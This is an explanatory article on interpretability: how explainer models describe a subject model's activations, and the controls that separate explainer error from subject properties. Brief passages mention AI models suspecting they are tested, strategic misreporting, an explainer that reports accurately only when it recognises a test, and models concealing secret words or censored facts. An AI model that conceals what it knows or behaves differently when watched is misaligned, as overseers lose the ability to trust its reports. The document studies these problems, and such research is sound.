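# Telling an explainer model's errors from the properties of the model it explains

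## How a second model explains a first, and where errors enter

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To do this, they compute huge quantities of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The field of interpretability tries to find out what those numbers represent. Researchers once did most of this work by hand, but they now give much of it to a second language model, which takes in the numbers, or text connected with them, and writes an explanation in plain English. Anthropic used such explanations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

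The subject model, or subject, is the model under study. The explainer is the model that describes or labels the subject's internals or behaviour. A judge is a model that decides whether an output or explanation meets a stated criterion. One model can fill more than one of these roles, and many explainers start as copies of the subject. Because an explainer is itself a language model with its own knowledge and writing habits, a surprising explanation may reveal something about the subject or may just be what the explainer tends to write.

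A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, usually thousands of numbers long, called an activation. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that researchers treat as representing one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, so researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split activations into many features with only a few active at once. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict one property from activations, such as whether a film review is positive. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against reading too much into a probe's success. It shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model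 may never use it, since activations can hold information left over from earlier processing.

### Three pipelines

The classical pipeline labels a feature from the texts that activate it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI built it in 2023, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the settings. The subject was GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The OpenAI researchers ran it on 50,000 text samples and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly, along with their activation values. GPT-4 then wrote a short label, which might be "Python code that reads and writes files." The researchers scored the label by how well a third model could predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. Researchers now apply the same steps to SAE features. The only information the explainer gets about the subject's computation is a selection of texts and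 activation values, and a label can fit 20 extreme texts well while missing what the neuron does on ordinary ones.

In a second pipeline, the explainer is a verbalizer, a model that takes activations as input and answers in text. Researchers don't have to collect examples first, and they can ask about a single moment in a conversation.

In the third pipeline, a judge grades an output. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) used Claude Sonnet to decide whether an explainer's answer was close enough in meaning to a hidden word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a harder judgement. They wanted to count explanations indicating that Claude suspected it was being tested, so the grader had to exclude those that merely described a task with the format of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model's grades 97% of the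 time. This is good agreement on how to classify the explanations, but it doesn't show whether they were true, because the judge read the explainer's text and never saw the subject's activations. For another grader, which scored reports on a deliberately misaligned model, the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their grades, which is weaker evidence than a match on fresh reports would be.

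### How an activation reaches a verbalizer

A language model first converts each input token into a vector. An activation is also a vector, so a researcher can insert one into the model's computation at a token's position. The main methods differ in where they insert the activation and whether they train the verbalizer to handle it.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) needs no training when the verbalizer is the subject itself. The researcher runs the subject on one text and copies out an activation. The verbalizer then reads a different prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the copied one, and the text the model writes next is the reading. With a prompt that asked for descriptions, the model described the last token of "Alexander the Great" as Great Britain in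 early layers, then as the Great Depression, and only in later layers as the king. An untrained model may handle inserted activations badly, so *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tuned the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, the researchers instructed the subject to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, stored the activations, and trained the verbalizer to answer a question about how the assistant was going to write.

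Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened that training to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting the text just before or after an activation. An activation oracle is a verbalizer fine-tuned to answer free-form questions in this way. Its prompt holds a layer number, a row of placeholder characters (one per activation) and a question. After the second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h already present at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

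h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from many sources. It also discards the length of v, so an oracle cannot recover anything the subject encodes only in that length.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a fixed prompt requesting four or five short descriptive snippets, instead of a question from the researcher. In that prompt, the activation replaces the embedding of one special token, which is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Another model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the snippets, and it is trained together with the explainer to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original.

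### What goes into a report

In each of these methods, the explainer samples a report r from a distribution P_θ(r | a, q), where a is the activation, q is the question or prompt, and θ denotes the explainer's weights. A reader wants to learn about a, but the report also depends on q and θ.

The verbalizer's weights can be a source of error. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the insertion point can add information, so a correct reading does not guarantee that the copied activation held all of it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, explain where the added information might come from. Suppose the subject model reads a sentence about a person called Alice, and the researcher asks the verbalizer for Alice's country of origin. The verbalizer may convey what the subject has learned about Alice,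 or it may recover only the name from the activation and answer from its own knowledge of people with such names.

Training also leaves explainer models with habits, some of them harmless. The NLAs were first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written in short paragraphs with bold headings, and the finished verbalizers still write that way. Other habits cause errors. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often give wrong answers when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some question-answering oracles, first trained on two or three million examples of reproducing the text before an activation, ignored the question on one test and reproduced that text instead.

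The wording of the question also affects the answer. In the same experiments, simple rewordings moved scores by 10% in either direction. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The experimenters averaged a model's activations over a scientific document and patched the result into a new prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic in one sentence, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt was an opening line that introduced a scientific abstract, the model's continuation carried information about the topic. The signal was weak, and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition, but anyone who had tried only the question would have concluded that the activation held no information about the document. The experimenters also ran the prompt without patching in an activation, to see what the model produced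 from the prompt alone.

A question can also suggest an answer to the explainer. In a case studied by Anthropic's researchers, Claude replied in Russian to an English message, and the NLA's unprompted text repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is stronger evidence than a yes from an activation oracle, because an oracle asked whether the subject took the user to be Russian could guess. The argument is sound about the question's influence, but the explainer's weights could still have shaped the text. The same researchers concede that an NLA could infer things that the activation does not encode.

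### Four cases behind one answer

Karvonen and colleagues introduce their method with a subject model fine-tuned to play the party game Taboo, in which it gives hints towards a secret word but never writes the word. Suppose the word is "moon". A researcher collects activations while the subject talks, passes them to an activation oracle and asks it for the secret word. The oracle's answer may come from any of the following.

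| Case | Do the activations carry the secret word? | Explainer's answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and reported | Yes | "moon" | The trace of the word in the activations |
| Present and missed | Yes | "cloud", or no word at all | A failure to put the trace into words |
| Absent and reported | No | "moon" | A guess, from habit or from the question |
| Right for an unrelated reason | Perhaps | "moon" | The subject's hints, which the explainer recovers and solves as a riddle |

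Three of the four rows contain the same answer, "moon", so the answer alone doesn't show which row produced it. A failure to name the word is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed the secret or the subject may not have one.

Bersia and Gaintseva found misses in oracles they trained, which often failed to name a word that a probe could still read inside the oracle. False reports are easy to imagine in this game, since the question makes clear that a secret word exists and "moon" is a likely guess. In the riddle, the subject has just mentioned tides and the night sky, so anyone reading the transcript could work out the word. An explainer that reconstructs those hints from the activations and reasons from them is performing text inversion. Its answer is correct, but the researcher learns nothing from it that wasn't available from the visible text. Barez and colleagues describe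 such shortcuts as severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers.

An answer of "moon" is evidence that a subject's activations carry a trace of the word only to the extent that the explainer gives that answer more often when the trace is there than when it is not. Suppose the explainer answers "moon" for nine in ten subjects whose activations carry the trace. If it also does so for one in ten of the others, the answer multiplies the odds of a trace by nine. If it does so for nine in ten of the others, the answer leaves the odds unchanged. Neither rate can be determined from a single report. Even knowing both wouldn't show whether the explainer read the activations or inferred the word from hints in the text, because hints about the moon come mostly from subjects whose secret is "moon". An explainer that used only the hints could therefore have excellent rates.

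In the secret-keeping experiments, the problem is error by the explainer rather than deceit by the subject. The researchers trained the subject to withhold a word, and they know what the word is. Barez and colleagues, writing about models that explain themselves, list confabulation, where a model gives a coherent account that does not match its computation, separately from strategic misreporting, where a model conceals what it could report. Tests with known answers measure errors of the first kind, along with gaps and lucky guesses. These tests assume that the explainer behaves the same way in the test as in use, so an explainer that recognised the test and reported accurately only there would pass.

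### The same problem in probes

Researchers faced a smaller version of this difficulty before verbalizers existed. Probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, could label words by part of speech with high accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether ELMo's activations encoded parts of speech or the probe had learned to label them itself. The second was plausible because, if an activation preserves the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

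Hewitt and Liang used a control task to estimate how much a probe can do by memory. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and gave every occurrence of that word the same tag, whatever the context. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

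A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and kept accuracy on real tags at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. The random-tag control also changed a conclusion about ELMo, the model being probed. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only have reflected easier access to the identity of each word.

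Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation, so that all success on them must come from the probe. That assumption looks doubtful because a random tag depends on the word's identity, which activations carry. A representation that makes this identity easy to find leaves the probe with less to memorise.

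Researchers still use the method, now with controls that test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The experimenters shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the layers in question beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

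Training a probe on scrambled labels can measure the probe's own contribution because the probe has no prior knowledge and learns only from its labels. A verbalizer starts with a language model's knowledge of the world, and the English question it receives may hint at the answer. To measure how much that knowledge and the question contribute, a researcher has to remove the activations and count how many answers stay the same.

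## Choosing between a copy of the subject and a different explainer

Before running a test like that, a researcher has to choose the explainer, which can be a copy of the subject fine-tuned to explain or a different model, perhaps a larger one. Barez and colleagues report that starting from the subject usually works better. The choice also affects how easily the researcher can later trace a surprising report to its source.

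### How much better a model explains itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several explainers on three kinds of question. For feature questions, the explainer had to say what sort of text activates a given feature. For patching questions, it had to predict whether the subject's answer would change, and to what, if researchers replaced some of the subject's activations on one prompt ("Paris is the capital of") with those from another ("Rome is the capital of"). For hint questions, it saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and had to predict how the subject's answer would change without the hint.

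The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. For patching and hints, the researchers ran the experiment on the subject and recorded the outcome. For features, they took labels that a language model had written for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features.

The subject for the feature questions was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested each explainer on held-out features and on whole activations, a kind of input no explainer had seen in training. For held-out features, a judge rated how well the description matched the label. For whole activations, they used the classical pipeline's test, which measures how well another model can predict activations from the description. The maximum for both scores is 100.

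| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier release) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Lookup of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy scored higher than a model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of similar size, trailed the copy by only six points on held-out features. But on whole activations, Qwen3-8B scored less than half as high as the copy, and lower than a lookup that repeats an existing label.

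An explainer could do well without being an exact copy of its subject. Llama-3-8B matched Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Llama-3.1-8B, and the two models' activations are 97% similar on the researchers' dot-product measure, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. The 70B model needed a projection, a linear map that converts the subject's activations to its own vector size, and did far better when the researchers first trained this map to align the two models' activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel argument about models that predict their own outputs, in which models are better at predicting models similar to them and every model is most similar to itself. General skill also matters. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B described the base version's features better than the base version itself did (57.1 against 43.5).

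The Qwen explainer gave exactly the right answer to 64.0% of patching questions about Qwen3-8B, and the Llama explainer to 54.1%. The gap was wider on hint questions, at 83.4% against 58.1%. When the researchers trained the Qwen explainer without the patched-in activation, it still scored 59.9% on patching questions, above Llama with the activation, so its accuracy there depends less on reading activations than it might seem. A likely reason is that a copy can often predict the subject's answer by working out what it would answer itself.

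Poor labels also distort the feature scores. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed only about 27% of them to plain errors by the explainer. They attributed 43.5% to poor labels and the rest to judge errors or features that activate too rarely to characterise. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described these as comparisons and contrasts, but the feature was labelled as technical terms about computation. Training can average out scattered mistakes of this kind, and the copy's descriptions did predict activations slightly better than the labels themselves (45.1 against 43.3). But training cannot average out a mistake repeated throughout the labels, and the model that scored these predictions might not have penalised one because it had also trained on Neuronpedia labels.

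### Reading across model families

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had Mistral's Ministral-8B read a Llama 3.1 model's activations to answer questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. After fine-tuning with the LatentQA method, a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84, while Ministral, fine-tuned the same way on Llama's activations, scored between 0.00 and 0.20. The comparison is slightly uneven because the Llama scores are averaged over 15 layers and the Ministral scores come from layer 15 alone, but Llama still scored between 0.30 and 0.83 at that layer. With Patchscopes, neither verbalizer scored above 0.22.

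Ministral failed because it could not interpret the other model's activations. It had the facts, since it scored between 0.45 and 0.85 when it received the original text instead.

Better translation between the two models can fix much of this. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) placed a trained adapter between subject and explainer, and measured how many words the explainer's answers shared with reference answers. Qwen3-4B scored 0.274 when reading Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 0.286 Llama scored when reading itself, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.296. However, the adapter was first trained to help the explainer reproduce the subject's input text (text inversion), and most of the test questions were about that text. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter explainer with an adapter described the features of a 1-billion-parameter subject better than a fine-tuned copy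 of that subject did. The larger explainer had no advantage when the subject had 4 billion parameters.

### What a copy can hide

Without a good adapter, a copy reads the subject's activations much better than a different model does, but it also shares the subject's knowledge, mistakes and gaps. Suppose a subject has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a copy reports "Sydney" from the subject's activations. As with Alice's country of origin, the answer may come from the explainer's own weights, and a copy's weights hold the same mistake. The answer would be much better evidence about the activations if it came from an explainer that normally says "Canberra". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments. Its verbalizer started from the same base model as the subject, and the experiments do not separate what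 the verbalizer read in the activations from what came from its own weights.

Training a copy to explain its subject also makes the two differ. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and framing had affected the original model's answers. They kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original's, but it still drifted a little. Where the correct explanations for the two versions differed, the trained model's explanations matched its own new behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. The researchers count this as a success for self-explanation. However, these explanations are wrong about the original, and the errors are hard to spot because the explanations are true of a very similar model. The explainers in this experiment worked from text, so verbalizers may behave differently.

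When the subject is itself a fine-tuned model, the researcher can start the explainer from the subject's base model instead. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on base models, unchanged, to versions fine-tuned to hint at different secret words. Given the same text, the verbalizers output another version's secret word at no more than 2.8% of positions. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on the fine-tuned subject often fail to detect the concept it hides.

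### Crossing explainers with subjects

With one explainer and one subject, a researcher cannot tell which of them is responsible for a low score. Testing several subjects, each with its own copy, doesn't help, because the explainer changes whenever the subject does. In a crossed design, every explainer reads every subject and answers the same questions. The score y of explainer i on subject j in run k then splits into five parts:

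y_ijk = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall mean score. The explainer effect α_i is explainer i's average across all subjects minus μ, and the subject effect β_j is subject j's average across all explainers minus μ. The interaction γ_ij is what remains of the average score for explainer i on subject j after subtracting μ, α_i and β_j. The noise ε_ijk varies from run to run. Each explainer-subject pair needs at least two runs, for example with different training seeds, to separate the noise from the interaction.

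The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Explainers A, B and C are fine-tuned copies of subjects A, B and C, and each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several runs.

| | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C | Explainer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 77 | 61 | 48 | 62 |
| Explainer B | 69 | 77 | 52 | 66 |
| Explainer C | 55 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Subject's mean | 67 | 63 | 50 | 60 |

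Explainer C averages 52 against an overall mean of 60, so its row effect is −8. It tends to do worse than the others whichever subject it explains. Subject C averages 50, a column effect of −10, and every explainer scores lowest on it. If only these two effects mattered, explainer C would score 60 − 8 − 10 = 42 on subject C. It scores 50, so the interaction is +8. The other two copies also have an interaction of +8 on their own subjects, and every mismatched pair has an interaction of −4.

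Explainer B scores 52 on subject C and copy C scores only 50, so subject C's column does not show the copy's advantage. B is the better choice for reading subject C because its general skill outweighs that advantage. A researcher who had tested only the copies would have seen 77 for pair B and 50 for pair C, and could not have worked out from those two scores that 14 points of the 27-point difference come from the explainers and 13 from the subjects.

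The same arithmetic works for a single surprising claim, such as a report that the subject suspects it is being tested. The researcher counts how often each explainer makes the claim about each subject on the same prompts. If one explainer makes it about every subject, the claim probably comes from the explainer. If all the explainers make it about one subject, the claim is more likely to reflect something about that subject. A claim that appears for only one pair of explainer and subject is ambiguous, since that explainer may be the only one that can detect the property, or the error may occur only with that pairing.

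Li, Guo and colleagues report enough scores to compare Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B explaining themselves and each other on two kinds of question. On patching questions, Qwen scored 64.0 on itself and 41.7 on Llama, while Llama scored 54.1 on Qwen and 48.6 on itself. The choice of explainer moves scores less than one point from the overall mean, and the choice of subject moves them about seven. Each model scored 4.2 points higher on itself than these two effects predict, and on hint questions the corresponding figure is 8.1. The subject effects are hard to interpret because the questions differed between subjects. Qwen's hint stated the answer outright, but Llama's gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question".

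Evidence of self-advantage is less consistent in other comparisons. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) crossed nearly the same pair of models, training each on 23,944 examples about itself or about the other. The examples asked whether a given edit to a prompt would change the subject's behaviour. Neither model did better on itself. The researchers are unsure why, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data when the questions are so varied. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage when it tested how much a model's written explanation helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. Explanations from the model itself closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap to perfect prediction than explanations from other families. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026),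 Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour from their records better than the models did from the same records (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). That could be a row effect, meaning that Sonnet is better at this kind of analysis whichever model is the subject.

The choice of questions can also hide an interaction. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) used probes in a three-by-three cross, predicting which questions Gemma, Llama and Qwen models would each answer correctly from their own and each other's activations. Gemma's activations were the best outside source in seven of nine factual comparisons, which looks like a row effect. A model's own activations had no consistent advantage on the full test sets. But the models agreed in being right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activations could substitute for another's. On the questions where they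 differed, a self-advantage of about 5% appeared in all nine factual comparisons, though not in mathematics. A crossed test therefore needs many questions on which the subjects differ.

It also needs an adapter or projection for many of the pairs, and a poor one lowers only that pair's score. The bad translation then appears in the results as an interaction, which a researcher could mistake for a copy's special access to itself.

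Column effects are even harder to interpret. Subject C's ten-point deficit could mean that its activations carry less of the requested information, that its answer key is worse, or that all three explainers share an error. If the explainers' training covered only concrete nouns and subject C's secret words are abstract, every explainer would fail on C, and the failure would appear as an effect of the subject. An error that affects all explainers equally on every subject lowers μ but doesn't change the comparisons. Adding a fourth explainer with the same training would only make the misleading estimate more precise. An explainer from another model family might share fewer of the errors, but agreement among explainers can never rule out a common one. Ruling it out requires a subject whose correct answer comes from a source other than an explainer.

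## Comparing the explainer with one that cannot see the subject

Building such a subject takes work, so a researcher can start with easier controls that remove or corrupt the explainer's evidence about the subject. If the explanations are just as good afterwards, there is no reason to credit them to that evidence. Leaving out the activations takes only a few prompts. Scrambling the evidence requires rerunning the whole analysis, and replacing the subject with a network of random weights usually requires training new tools for it as well.

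### Leaving out the activations

A verbalizer will answer a question even without activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of this on oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3 has learned facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers hoped that an oracle could extract these facts, but it revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning it to answer questions had weakened the training that made Qwen3 withhold them. Someone who tested the oracle only with activations could have attributed to them facts that the oracle had already learned.

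The same oracles seem to repeat certain answers regardless of the problem. The researchers gave Qwen3 arithmetic problems and asked an oracle to predict each result from the activations before Qwen3 had answered. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including those whose true answers were −8369 and 138. The researchers acknowledge that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers. Still, a reader who saw only a problem whose answer was 12 would have overestimated the oracle's accuracy.

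A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than a score that stays the same. An explainer that was never trained on empty slots may answer badly just because the input is unfamiliar. Inserting activations from an unrelated text avoids this, since the explainer gets a normal input that holds nothing relevant to the question.

### The text-only baseline

An explainer without the subject's activations has only the question and its own knowledge. An explainer with the activations may also recover the subject's text from them, so it is fairer to give that text to the explainer without activations and ask it the same question.

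Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this text-only baseline on their six kinds of fact question, giving Llama 3.1 the text that the subject had read, followed by the question. It averaged 0.64, the same as the Llama verbalizer they had fine-tuned with the LatentQA method. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though the researchers inserted each activation at all 32 layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. When Ministral was both subject and verbalizer, the text-only baseline scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the fine-tuned verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

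The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. Its average rose by 0.11, to 0.49, when the researchers ran the Llama evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate GPUs. That is still below plain prompting, but a change of this size from the order of processing is a reason not to read much into small gaps between scores.

Despite the tie at 0.64, the fine-tuned verbalizer may have used what the subject had computed. The subject, the verbalizer and the baseline are all versions of one Llama model, so a verbalizer that read "yen" from the subject's activations would score the same as one that recovered "Japan" and worked out the answer itself. Earlier papers used these questions to show that verbalizers work, but the questions can't distinguish between these two cases.

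### Text inversion, step by step

For the verbalizer to answer afresh, the activations must contain enough of the text to answer from. Li and colleagues tested this directly:

1. They trained another Llama, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages. Its task was to write out each passage from the subject's layer-15 activations.
2. They ran the subject on the text of the fact questions, which the inverter had not trained on, and had the inverter rebuild that text from the activations.
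3. They gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama that had no access to activations.
4. They compared its answers with the verbalizer's.

With activations from every token, the inverter rebuilt the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. The ordinary Llama then did as well on the rebuilt text as on the original.

| Question | Number of questions | Fine-tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Original text | Rebuilt text |
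|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

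Patchscopes receives the activation of a single token, which holds much less of the text. The best inverter for single-token activations scored only 13 on BLEU, and its reconstructions often kept a sentence's structure but lost its key words. Even so, an ordinary Llama reading these reconstructions averaged about 0.3, while Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 when the researchers limited it to one source layer and one insertion layer.

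The averages weight each kind of question equally, but the two kinds about athletes make up two-thirds of all the questions, and the fine-tuned verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only baseline on both. If every question counted equally, the verbalizer would score about 0.71 and the baseline about 0.66. Li and colleagues mention one possible reason unrelated to the subject. Only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted, and an ordinary Llama often takes longer to get to the point, while the verbalizer had learned to be brief. This may not be the whole reason. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama on the LatentQA questions and answers with text in place of activations, and it averaged only 0.54 on rebuilt text. So on the athlete questions, the activations may have given the verbalizer something that the text did not.

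Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer could answer by inversion, but not that it does. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) indicates how much of a verbalizer's performance inversion could account for. An inverter built on Qwen3-4B, trained only to rebuild the source text, scored 0.411 overall in a comparison with verbalizers trained on questions and answers, two of which scored 0.433 and 0.516. A much smaller inverter, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 0.348 to 0.409 after a round of training that favoured its better reconstructions. A question-trained verbalizer of the same size scored 0.374. An explainer that isn't given the question can therefore achieve most of a question-trained verbalizer's score by recovering text, but the best of these verbalizers still scored clearly higher.

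Activation oracles are especially likely to work by inversion. In about 600,000 of their million training examples, the task is to predict the words before or after an activation. Karvonen and colleagues never included the tokens whose activations the oracle received among the words to predict, so the oracle could not succeed by naming those tokens. It still learned to recover the neighbouring text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce this reliance on inversion by training on questions that an oracle can't answer that way. Combined with training on text the subject had written, this modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and invented detail.

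The inverter takes much more compute than the text-only baseline, which needs no training. Li and colleagues needed about 96 GPU-hours to train an inverter that reads all the activations and 192 for one that reads a single activation, compared with 72 for the verbalizer. If the baseline scores well below the verbalizer even when given the full text, inversion can't easily explain the verbalizer's lead.

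### How much text the baseline needs

The result also depends on which text the baseline receives. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers collected places where Qwen3-32B backtracked while reasoning about arithmetic, often with the word "Wait". They asked an oracle what the model was about to reconsider and gave it activations from only a few tokens. A language model given just those tokens as text got none of 181 cases right. When it was also given the user's original problem, it got 51 right. A researcher who used only the first baseline would have credited the activations with all of the oracle's correct answers.

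The oracle did better than both baselines, but only about 10% of its answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 out of 2,300. This stricter filter is the right comparison because activations can carry information from anything the subject has already read or written. For behaviour in a real conversation, the baseline should therefore get the whole transcript up to that point.

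In one comparison, the oracles convincingly outperformed a model that saw only the text. The researchers steered Qwen3 towards talking like a pirate by adding a vector for that concept to its activations. At a low strength, the output was nearly identical to the normal text, and a language model reading it detected no change. The oracle still detected the shift, so it could not have relied on recovering the output.

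### The same text with different activations

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and vary the subject's state. The explainer's answers should then change, unless they depend only on the text.

The LessWrong researchers gave Qwen3 either a complete problem, such as one that stated the length and width of a swimming pool, or the same problem with the dimensions missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning about both versions. The oracle received activations from these phrases and had to say whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. A single report of missing information from this oracle would therefore not have been evidence that any was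 missing, however plausible the report sounded.

A negative result like this could occur because the oracle didn't use the subject's state or because the activations at those phrases contained little information about it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Natural language autoencoders did much better on a similar test. In the secret-word experiment from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizers named the right version's word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at 2.8% at most. So a given word was at least four times as likely to appear when the subject was hiding it. Neither text inversion nor a habit of the verbalizer can explain this, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for every version, and the text contained none of the words.

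### Scrambled evidence

Some explainers never receive activations. They run experiments on the subject, read the results and write up a conclusion, much as a human researcher would. Their own knowledge can already contain the answer if someone has published it.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an explainer on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular task inside a model. Most of the components here were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent could check which tokens a head attended to, convert the head's output into word probabilities, or replace that output with one from another prompt. It made about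 14 tool calls per component. A judge, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanation to one of the descriptions that human researchers had published. Over six circuits from earlier papers, the agent looked competitive with the human experts.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any tools. It listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each kind did. Its lists exactly matched the published analysis for four of the six groups of heads. This recall had not been obvious from the agent's ordinary reports, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and its results were not perfect. The judge could recall the circuit too, though with more mistakes.

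An explainer can produce an answer without evidence even if it hasn't memorised it. In another of the six tasks, the subject had to remember which box held which object. Claude did not recognise the published circuit, but it described a procedure broadly like the one in the paper. The task has a limited number of sensible solutions, so an informed guess can score well.

To see whether the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed each result with a scrambled copy of itself:

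r′ = (1 − α) · r + α · π(r)

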